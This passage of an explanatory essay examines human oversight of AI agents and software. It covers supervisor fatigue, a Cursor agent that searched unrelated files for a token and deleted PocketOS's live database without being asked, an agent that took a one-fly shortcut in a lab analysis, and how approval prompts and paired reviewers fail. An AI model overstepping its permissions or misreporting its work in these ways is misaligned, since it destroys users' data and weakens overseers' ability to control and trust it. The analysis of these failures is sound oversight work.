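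In the systems Passi and Singh have examined, companies put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than explaining clearly what an agent has done. The explanation can be very long. In one study, researchers asked a team of five agents which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, and a user would have had to read them all to check how the agents reached their answer.

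Observation matters because an agent can reach a correct result by a bad method. At a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers gave an agent data on fruit flies and asked it to compare how they moved when a light was on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. With a different fly in the data, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

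The laboratory also had a quick way to check another task, in which an agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. A scientist plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate as a fly walks, so a glance at the plot could show that something had gone wrong early in the analysis. The plot is far more useful than a scrolling log of everything the agent does, but it can miss errors. One programming language the agent might use numbers video frames from zero and another from one, and a mix-up would attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looked plausible.

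Anyone who writes instructions for an agent also has to judge how much of the method to specify. The laboratory's scientists argued about this. The agent filled gaps in their requests with its own assumptions, but when they specified too much, they had solved the problem themselves and the agent only assembled the answer.

Passi and Singh therefore want the people who build agents and the organisations that use them to share the work. Builders could let a user click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. Organisations could insist on access to the agent's records before buying it, decide who may halt it or withdraw its passwords, and give those people paid time for the job. Like the interviews, the fieldwork describes a small number of expert users, and it can't show how much meeting the four conditions would reduce failures. Even so, the claim that intervention depends on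 the other three conditions is convincing, because a person who can't tell that something is wrong has no reason to intervene.

### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, they say, so people have to judge its work as it happens, which requires attention, skill at the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. Using the agent gradually erodes all three through fatigue and lack of practice, much as Bainbridge said happened to plant operators under automation.

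Mitchell and colleagues go beyond Bainbridge by describing how tired supervisors could make the agent itself worse. Companies use people's approval as a measure of success when they train and evaluate models. If users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that describe their work that way, which makes them harder to supervise. The paper presents this loop as a possibility. Training on users' approval helped produce OpenAI's flattering model of 2025, which makes the loop more believable, but those users were rating conversations and not an agent's actions.

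This position paper reports no measurements of its own. It cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, research on other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the interview study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be.

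The argument also combines fatigue, which sets in during a session and can ease with a break, with loss of skill, which happens over months and which only practice can reverse. The fall in blocked commands during sessions in Anthropic's experiment looks like fatigue or habit, and doesn't show whether people lost skill. Long-term loss of skill is plausible, particularly because Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but proving it would take a study that followed the same people for months.

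Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both. Employers could enforce breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without an agent. A user could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related changes in one finished batch. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer finds them, much as Anthropic did with its altered commands. But planted errors can turn into surveillance of staff, and people may dislike a tool that repeatedly requires them to think.

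The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. That difference is real, but the 17 developers had still adapted, by handing over smaller tasks, writing more tests and, unfortunately, taking shortcuts.

### Should people check only plans and results?

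Many programmers would reply that a person shouldn't be following every action. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a common arrangement in which a person hands over a task with a clear goal and limits, stays close enough to interrupt, and judges the work by evidence such as passing tests and screenshots. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. On this view, the job that Mitchell and her colleagues describe is badly designed, and someone who instead makes a few large decisions a day, with time to think about each, should stay alert and keep using their knowledge.

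This approach suits most programming, where people can test a result before anyone relies on it and restore the old version if it fails. It also matches how people behave, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions by other companies' agents are irreversible, so people can usually still correct mistakes they find in a later check.

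But a plan shows only what an agent is supposed to do, and the fruit-fly analysis shows that a correct result isn't enough either. A check at the end comes too late for the 0.8 per cent of actions that are irreversible, which would be about 8,000 in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million. People who look only at plans and results therefore need something else to stop irreversible actions while the agent is working.

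### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a long post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

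The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes, it came across a login credential that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data.

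The agent sent Railway a single request with the token. Railway's system deleted the volume within nine seconds, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the recent backups seemed to have disappeared with it.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

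Railway recovered the database within days, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was much smaller than Crane had feared when he wrote the post, although the deletion had already disrupted the rental firms' Saturday.

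Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* cautions that Crane's account leans heavily on this explanation, which isn't wholly reliable. A language model asked for reasons will generate plausible ones whether or not they match what caused the action. The request to Railway and the missing data are much better evidence.

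PocketOS had standing instructions that, according to Crane, included rules against guessing and against running destructive commands without being asked. The rule the agent quoted on destructive commands referred specifically to Git, a program that stores versions of code. It could have been broader, but a broader rule would still have left the decision to the model.

Checking the plan would probably not have prevented the deletion, which arose in the middle of the job. An approval prompt might have, although it would have shown only a web request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identification number, without indicating that the volume held live data. A careful engineer might have rejected the request, but most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were more obviously dangerous. Someone watching the screen would have had to step in before the agent sent the request,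 and the best chance was when it began searching unrelated files for a token.

Permissions were a better place to prevent the deletion. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create. A narrower token might not have been enough, because the kinds he listed mostly limit access to one workspace, project or environment. A token for managing the live service's web addresses could presumably still have been used to delete its data. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses. Failing that, it could have stored the token where the agent couldn't read it and kept a recent backup with another company.

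Railway could have prevented the loss most simply, by delaying deletions requested by programs. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program's request took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer lost a live database by using the same kind of request on the wrong volume (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee confirmed that such requests bypassed the 48-hour delay. By the customer's account, a person made the mistake, so the missing delay was dangerous even without an agent.

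After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the two companies were also working together on better tools. The delay protects only data held at Railway. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

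The new delay gives people a realistic chance to step in when an agent deletes the wrong thing, though it doesn't make that mistake less likely. Crane noticed the April deletion and raised the alarm within ten minutes, which was too late to stop it. Under the new rule, he would have had more than 47 hours left to undo it.

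## Where does human control run out?

Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion and undo it, which nobody could have done in nine seconds. A person can prevent harm by stepping in only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm.

The clothes shop failed this test on the night the courier changed its codes, although its engineer did well. The refund service was paying out about £600 a minute. If the manager regards a £10,000 loss as serious, people had about 17 minutes to stop the payments. The alarm took 30 minutes to go off, and the engineer needed ten more to decide and act. Even an instant response to the alarm would have come 13 minutes too late. If the alarm had gone off after five minutes, the same engineer would have stopped the payments at about £9,000.

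In other cases the delay comes from deciding what to do. Knight Capital had 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect a program, but nobody had instructions for doing so. The condition also has to hold when people respond more slowly than usual, because an on-call engineer who usually answers in five minutes will sometimes sleep through the first call.

When a company can't get its staff to respond faster, it can often delay the harm instead, as Railway did. If the shop had held every refund for a day, its staff could have cancelled all 600 mistaken payments in the morning, but every honest customer would have waited an extra day.

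Where neither approach works, only limits that people set beforehand can help, and those cover only what somebody foresaw. Some limits require much less foresight than others. A check that the warehouse has scanned the parcel stops one kind of mistake. A rule that halts the service after 200 refunds in a night stops any fault that pays out too much, including faults nobody has imagined, though it would also halt the service on a busy night after a sale. It would not stop a fault that refused valid refunds or sent customers' addresses to strangers.

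### Repairing Voyager 1 from Earth

A very slow response is good enough if the harm develops even more slowly. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant human-made object. On 14 November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, though it still received commands and otherwise worked normally. *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2024) explains how the laboratory's engineers repaired it.

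In March 2024 the engineers traced the fault to one of the three onboard computers, which packages data for transmission. A single memory chip had failed, and some of the computer's code was lost. They couldn't repair the chip, so they decided to move the code elsewhere in memory. No free space was large enough to hold all of it, so they divided it into sections, stored these in different places, adjusted them to keep them working together, and corrected every reference to the old location.

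A radio signal took about 22½ hours to reach Voyager and as long to return. The engineers sent the first section on 18 April and learned on 20 April that it worked. They had science operations back to normal by June. Because each exchange took 45 hours, they had time for only about 84 exchanges in sequence during the five months before 20 April. The fault wasn't getting worse, so that was enough to save the spacecraft, though NASA lost some months of data.

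In mid-November 2026 Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day, so a signal now takes 24 hours each way. It had just stopped sending data again, though it still sends a strong radio signal. The team noticed the problem on 14 November, three years to the day after the earlier failure (NASA, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*, 2026). The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said "We can't do anything fast," but was confident that the data would return (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). NASA had no progress to announce on 27 November (Tangermann, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, 2026).

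Operators would lose control of Voyager 1 if it could no longer point its antenna at Earth, because no correction could reach it. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division in charge of the mission, told Foust that a part inside a fuel tank is breaking up and could disable the thrusters that keep the antenna pointed at Earth. He worries about this more than about the spacecraft's dwindling power.

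### Software that nobody can recall

Human control depends more on whether someone maintains the software and can get a correction to it than on how far away it is. NASA spends about $5–7 million a year to keep the two distant Voyager probes running. A cheap home security camera a few streets from the company that sold it may be impossible to fix, leaving its owner no control except unplugging it, because the company has closed, never built a way to update it, or can't persuade the owner to install updates.

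PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites, has many add-ons and related projects that volunteers once maintained but no longer do. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, set up a security team for these projects. Its tasks include finding solutions for those with no active maintainers, according to Barnes in *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*.

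AI models that people download raise a different problem, because users may not want a correction even when one exists. Such a model is a large file of numbers, and once someone has copied it to their own computers, the developer can publish a better version but can't change or delete the copy. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. If people had been able to download it, copies would still be in use, and some users would probably prefer them.

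| Software | Who can correct it | How a correction arrives | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | NASA's engineers | By radio, in about a day | The antenna no longer points at Earth |
| A chatbot on its developer's computers | The developer | The developer replaces the model for everyone | Nobody notices the fault |
| PHP on a website's server | PHP's developers | The website's operator installs it | The operator doesn't install it |
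| A camera whose maker has closed | Usually nobody | It doesn't | There is nobody to write one |
| A downloaded AI model | Whoever holds the copy | Each user installs a new version or retrains the old one | The user prefers the old behaviour |

A hospital that has tested a downloaded model can keep using exactly that version, and no developer can change it overnight, as CrowdStrike changed the data on its customers' computers. People who run a copy can also switch it off. A downloaded model can therefore still be under human control, but that control has passed from one developer to thousands of people the developer doesn't know. This doesn't prevent harm when the person running the copy is the one causing it. That person can also retrain the model to remove the developer's restrictions, so the developer's last reliable decision is whether to release the file.

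### PHP's emergency fixes, October 2026

Even people who can write and release fixes may have more to make than they can manage. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a website's server. One flaw was in a safety limit that stops requests from using too much memory. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind, later treat it as valid and corrupt its own memory, which an attacker could exploit to take over the server.

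The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the repair took so long. A developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it, and every possible repair risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't settle on one. Few people understood that part of PHP well enough to help, and they had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

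AI then removed the main reason for waiting. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, which the firm had developed with the help of AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did. But people still had to choose among the same awkward repairs, which took them 71 days and eventually meant working through weekends and around the clock.

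PHP's developers had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but they moved the release forward after the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online on 20 October (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest attacks to 17 October, before the numbers leaked, and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out.

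The time condition applies to repairs as well as to stopping a program. People must write, test and install a fix before somebody exploits the flaw. For PHP, attackers made their first attempts 67 days after Calif's report. The developers released the fix four days later, on day 71, and many operators were later still because their servers ran outdated versions.

Some operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took their websites offline until they could update them. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns are not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites. Going offline was a sensible way to gain time, though it meant accepting a definite outage to avoid a possible break-in. By 30 October, Whittaker was reporting that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security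 industry had overreacted. That is hard to answer, because the outcome would look much the same whether the precautions had worked or had been unnecessary.

### More flaws than people can repair

Ten weeks of urgent work did not fully repair PHP. In November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, and one of those fixes completed a repair from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

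Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group the reports, but the PHP Foundation says "a person makes every call and works on every patch".

A backlog grows quickly when reports outnumber repairs. If a team can repair eight flaws a week and researchers report ten real ones, it will have 104 known, unrepaired flaws after a year. If AI doubles the reports to 20 a week, the backlog will be 624. People outside the team know about each one, and attackers with similar tools may find them too.

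The team could work faster by testing each fix less, but then more fixes would break things. At the Dutch bank ING, about 2.4 per cent of changes caused a serious incident. If security fixes are about as risky, an organisation that installs 500 of them in a month should expect them to cause about 12 serious incidents, and probably more if it rushes them.

More searching should still make software safer in the end. The PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade, and an attacker could have found them at any time. The trouble comes before then, because AI has made flaws much easier to find but hasn't made it much easier to choose a repair that won't break a few million websites.

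The outages of November 2026 show why people should be cautious about linking such repairs to a particular failure. Between 11 and 17 November, faults hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. The only outage that an official linked to hurried repairs was the National Security Agency's, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the patching of flaws that AI had found.

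### How much of the code does anyone read?

AI can also write the repairs, which would relieve the shortage of programmers but leave fewer people who understand the code when a repair goes wrong.

*Claude on call* reports that Anthropic produces, on average, eight times as much code per engineer per quarter as it did between 2021 and 2025. Every change has a named human owner and needs approval before it joins the main version. But if engineers spend the same amount of time reading code as they used to, each line gets an eighth of the attention it once did. An approval record shows that somebody agreed to a change but gives little indication of how closely they looked at it.

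Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80 per cent of the execution. The 17 developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise described planning carefully and then skimming the result. Neither study measures the share of agent-written code that a person reads, which could be high for a payment system and close to zero for a prototype. Osmani warns against accepting an agent's summary in place of a review, and wants the reviewer to be given the actual changes, the test results and the logs.

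*Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code for an internal product, about a million lines in five months. The engineers could review changes but didn't have to, and they gradually left nearly all the reviewing to other agents. Their job was to describe what they wanted, write the rules the code had to follow, and build tools that let agents test the product.

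For a while, OpenAI's engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, the kind of simplifying work that is needed under Lehman's second law. They couldn't keep up, so they wrote their standards into the project and had agents do the cleaning as well. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells Codex, and the product is too new to be a demanding test of maintenance. The company admits that it doesn't know how the structure of such a program will hold up over years.

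Even before AI, nobody understood every line of a large program, but an engineer investigating a fault could usually ask a colleague who remembered why a line was there. If AI agents wrote, reviewed and later cleaned up the line, the engineer has only the written records and another agent to help read them.

### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

The dispute over who should answer alarms is about this loss of understanding. Tane argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (August 2026) that companies have organised on-call work around a shortage of human attention. Teams set alarm thresholds high to limit how often they wake an engineer. If an AI agent investigates instead, a company can run thousands of sensitive checks and look into small changes that it now ignores.

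In Tane's scheme, an agent examines each alert and closes false alarms, recording its reasoning. When it finds a real fault, it tests several explanations at once, then either fixes the problem or proposes a code change with the evidence. It pages a person only for something truly new. The engineer's job becomes saying yes or no, which Tane calls "judgement, not archaeology". He is building a company on this idea.

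At Anthropic, Claude reads the alarms from the system that builds and tests the company's software, and uses written criteria to decide which ones need a person. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening an engineer asked it why about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that someone had switched on that morning, and judged that the change was safe to reverse. A colleague reversed it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were running again.

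The example is encouraging, but it comes from a company that sells the tool, and a failure in that part of its business mostly delays its own programmers. Anthropic concedes that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but doesn't say how often it is wrong. Fourteen minutes is also longer than the clothes shop's engineer took to switch off the refunds. When a fault is losing money, someone should stop the service without waiting for a human or an AI to finish explaining it.

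Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He treats an agent on call as a controller, like an autopilot. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. An AI agent is complex enough to handle many kinds of fault, and Hochstein expects it to succeed in many cases, but the same complexity makes its behaviour hard to predict. He cites an OpenAI talk about recent security incidents in which agents pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would.

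Tane expects an agent that can't solve a problem to call a person. Hochstein worries that it will try a repair first and make things worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. They may also have to counteract the agent's changes while it keeps trying. This is a prediction, and Hochstein cites no outage where it has happened. People can also make an incident worse while trying to fix it, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they removed good code from seven servers.

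Hochstein's and Tane's views are closer than they seem, because Hochstein's scenario requires an agent with permission to change the live system. Tane suggests that teams start by letting an agent only read the data and post its findings, and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Little can go wrong until the team lets the agent make changes. The team can then limit the risk by allowing only actions that are easy to reverse, stopping the agent after two failed attempts, and keeping an off switch that doesn't depend on the agent.

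Tane's arithmetic is a bigger problem. If an agent examines 5,000 weak signals a day and wrongly decides that 1 per cent of them need a person, it will page somebody 50 times a day. Google's limit of two incidents in a 12-hour shift allows four a day, so the agent would have to make this mistake on fewer than one in 1,000 signals, even if there were no real incidents. An agent strict enough to manage that will also close some real faults as false alarms, and nobody will know unless a person regularly reads a sample of the closed signals.

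The engineers would also see only the strangest faults and get little practice on ordinary ones, as Bainbridge warned. Approving or rejecting an agent's proposal at three in the morning is much like answering an approval prompt, which people do badly enough that Anthropic made a classifier the default.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

If people can't read everything, a company can have one AI check another. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10 per cent still get through.

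Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| How the two reviewers' errors are related | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 10 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 55 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 100 |

When two reviewers each catch 90 per cent of faults, both will miss about 10 faults in 1,000 if their errors are independent, and about 55 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A company that measures each reviewer separately and assumes independence may therefore miss more than five times as many faults as it expects. To find out, it has to give both reviewers the same known faults and count how many both miss.

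In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers blocked 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped 6. Apparently the commands that the classifier missed also tended to look harmless to people.

Two AI reviewers could easily overlap more than that, especially if they are copies of one model or learned from similar material. In PHP, Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, in code more than ten years old. Reviewers that find the same problems may also miss the same ones, though a single coincidence is only weak evidence of this.

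Using two different models helps less if both rely on the same mistaken information. If one agent writes the clothes shop's refund code from the courier's old manual, and a second agent from another company reviews it against the same manual, both will accept that the courier's code means "parcel returned". Counting the parcels in the warehouse would expose the mistake, even if a very simple program did the counting. Osmani recommends separate agents for writing, reviewing, testing and security checks. This is a good start, but it matters more that at least one of them looks at something the others haven't seen.

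A person can provide a different kind of check, especially someone who knows the business. For example, a warehouse manager who can't read the code might well ask what happens when a customer prints a return label but keeps the coat.

### What people still decide

AI found a working attack on PHP, but people still had to decide which websites a repair should be allowed to break. A model could have recommended an answer, perhaps a good one, but people had to choose whose losses mattered more. The foundation's remedy for the long delay was to let a majority decide. The operators who took their sites offline made a similar choice, accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one.

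People also decide what an agent may do on its own. Osmani suggests asking how quickly they would know that the agent was wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove that it was right. By this standard, a company might safely give an agent more freedom to rewrite a payment system with strong tests and an easy rollback than to write documents that nobody can check. A company that can't say how quickly it would notice an error doesn't know whether the time condition holds.

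A person should decide whether to take any action that can't be reversed, such as releasing a downloadable model. These decisions are rare compared with the thousands of alerts and code changes that agents handle, so a person can think each one through. Tests of human reviewers give little reason to think that having people approve everything else as well would help.

Someone must also decide when to stop maintaining a system. While NASA's engineers were trying to restore Voyager 1's data, the agency was shutting down Terra, an Earth-observing satellite launched in 1999 for a six-year mission. Money spent on old spacecraft could pay for new ones, and NASA has said it will no longer extend missions almost automatically. Engineers can estimate how long Voyager's thrusters will last, but NASA's managers have to decide whether its data are worth another year's work.

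## Who is answerable when supervision fails?

When the people in charge of software make a bad decision, somebody may have to explain it, pay for the damage or face punishment. The clothes shop could deal with its £24,000 mistake by holding a meeting and writing to some customers. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, the criminal case lasted more than five years, and the only person convicted was the one whose job was to watch the car.

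### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on a test route in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any pedestrian crossing. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Uber's rules told operators to watch the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

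The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the software's records and from cameras in the car that pointed at the road and at the operator. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. An account belonging to her was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

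The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to handle people crossing the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. It kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions. Without those it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

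The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second without braking or alerting the operator, because the engineers were worried about violent braking for false alarms. After that second, the software calculated that the hardest braking Uber allowed couldn't prevent a collision, in which case it was programmed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from her and would have needed about 21 metres to stop with full braking on that road. Brakes take a moment to work, so it might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

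Uber relied on the operator to make up for all this. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Someone who took a second and a half to react and then braked fully would have needed about 51 metres to stop, so they had to notice Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 194 metres away.

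But the investigators also called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Parasuraman and colleagues had found such complacency in 1993, so Uber could have expected some of its operators to lose attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018 its managers had already identified 18 operators who broke the ban on using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the others. Yet they rarely looked at the videos unless somebody reported a colleague, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's.

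### Why prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. But the board doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

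The decision on criminal charges first went to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of a neighbouring county, because the local office had worked with Uber before. In a letter that gave no reasons, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and sent the case back so that the local prosecutors could consider charging the operator, Vasquez. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, recounts that Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. That charge makes the grand jury's or prosecutor's reasoning about Vasquez easier to guess than Polk's about the company.

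In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was inevitable, NHPR reported.

Polk did not explain the decision not to charge Uber, so the reasons can only be inferred. Arizona let companies test with a person in the car without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan, so Uber may have broken no testing rule by using a single operator or by switching off the Volvo's own emergency brakes. A court could also judge Vasquez's conduct from one evening's video, whereas to convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to connect a death to decisions that many employees had made over more than a year, each for a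 reason that sounded sensible at the time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*), so no civil jury divided the responsibility either.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided responsibility in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

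Tesla's software checked whether McGee was paying attention. If he ignored its warnings, he received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. But he could cancel the penalty immediately by shifting into park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it.

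In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter wrongdoing.

The judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that on 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF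 Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) object to any legal duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August.

That last objection has some force, because a court with hindsight can always think of one more feature. But Tesla could have foreseen that a penalty a driver can cancel in seconds might not change the driver's behaviour. McGee's car had disabled Autopilot 23 times, and he was still using his phone.

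The Florida jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee, so the two cases don't show that Arizona's law blames drivers while Florida's blames companies. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage and make each party pay its share, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Vasquez was also employed by Uber to watch, while McGee was a customer, and the jury heard how Tesla had advertised the product he was relying on.

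### Is nobody responsible?

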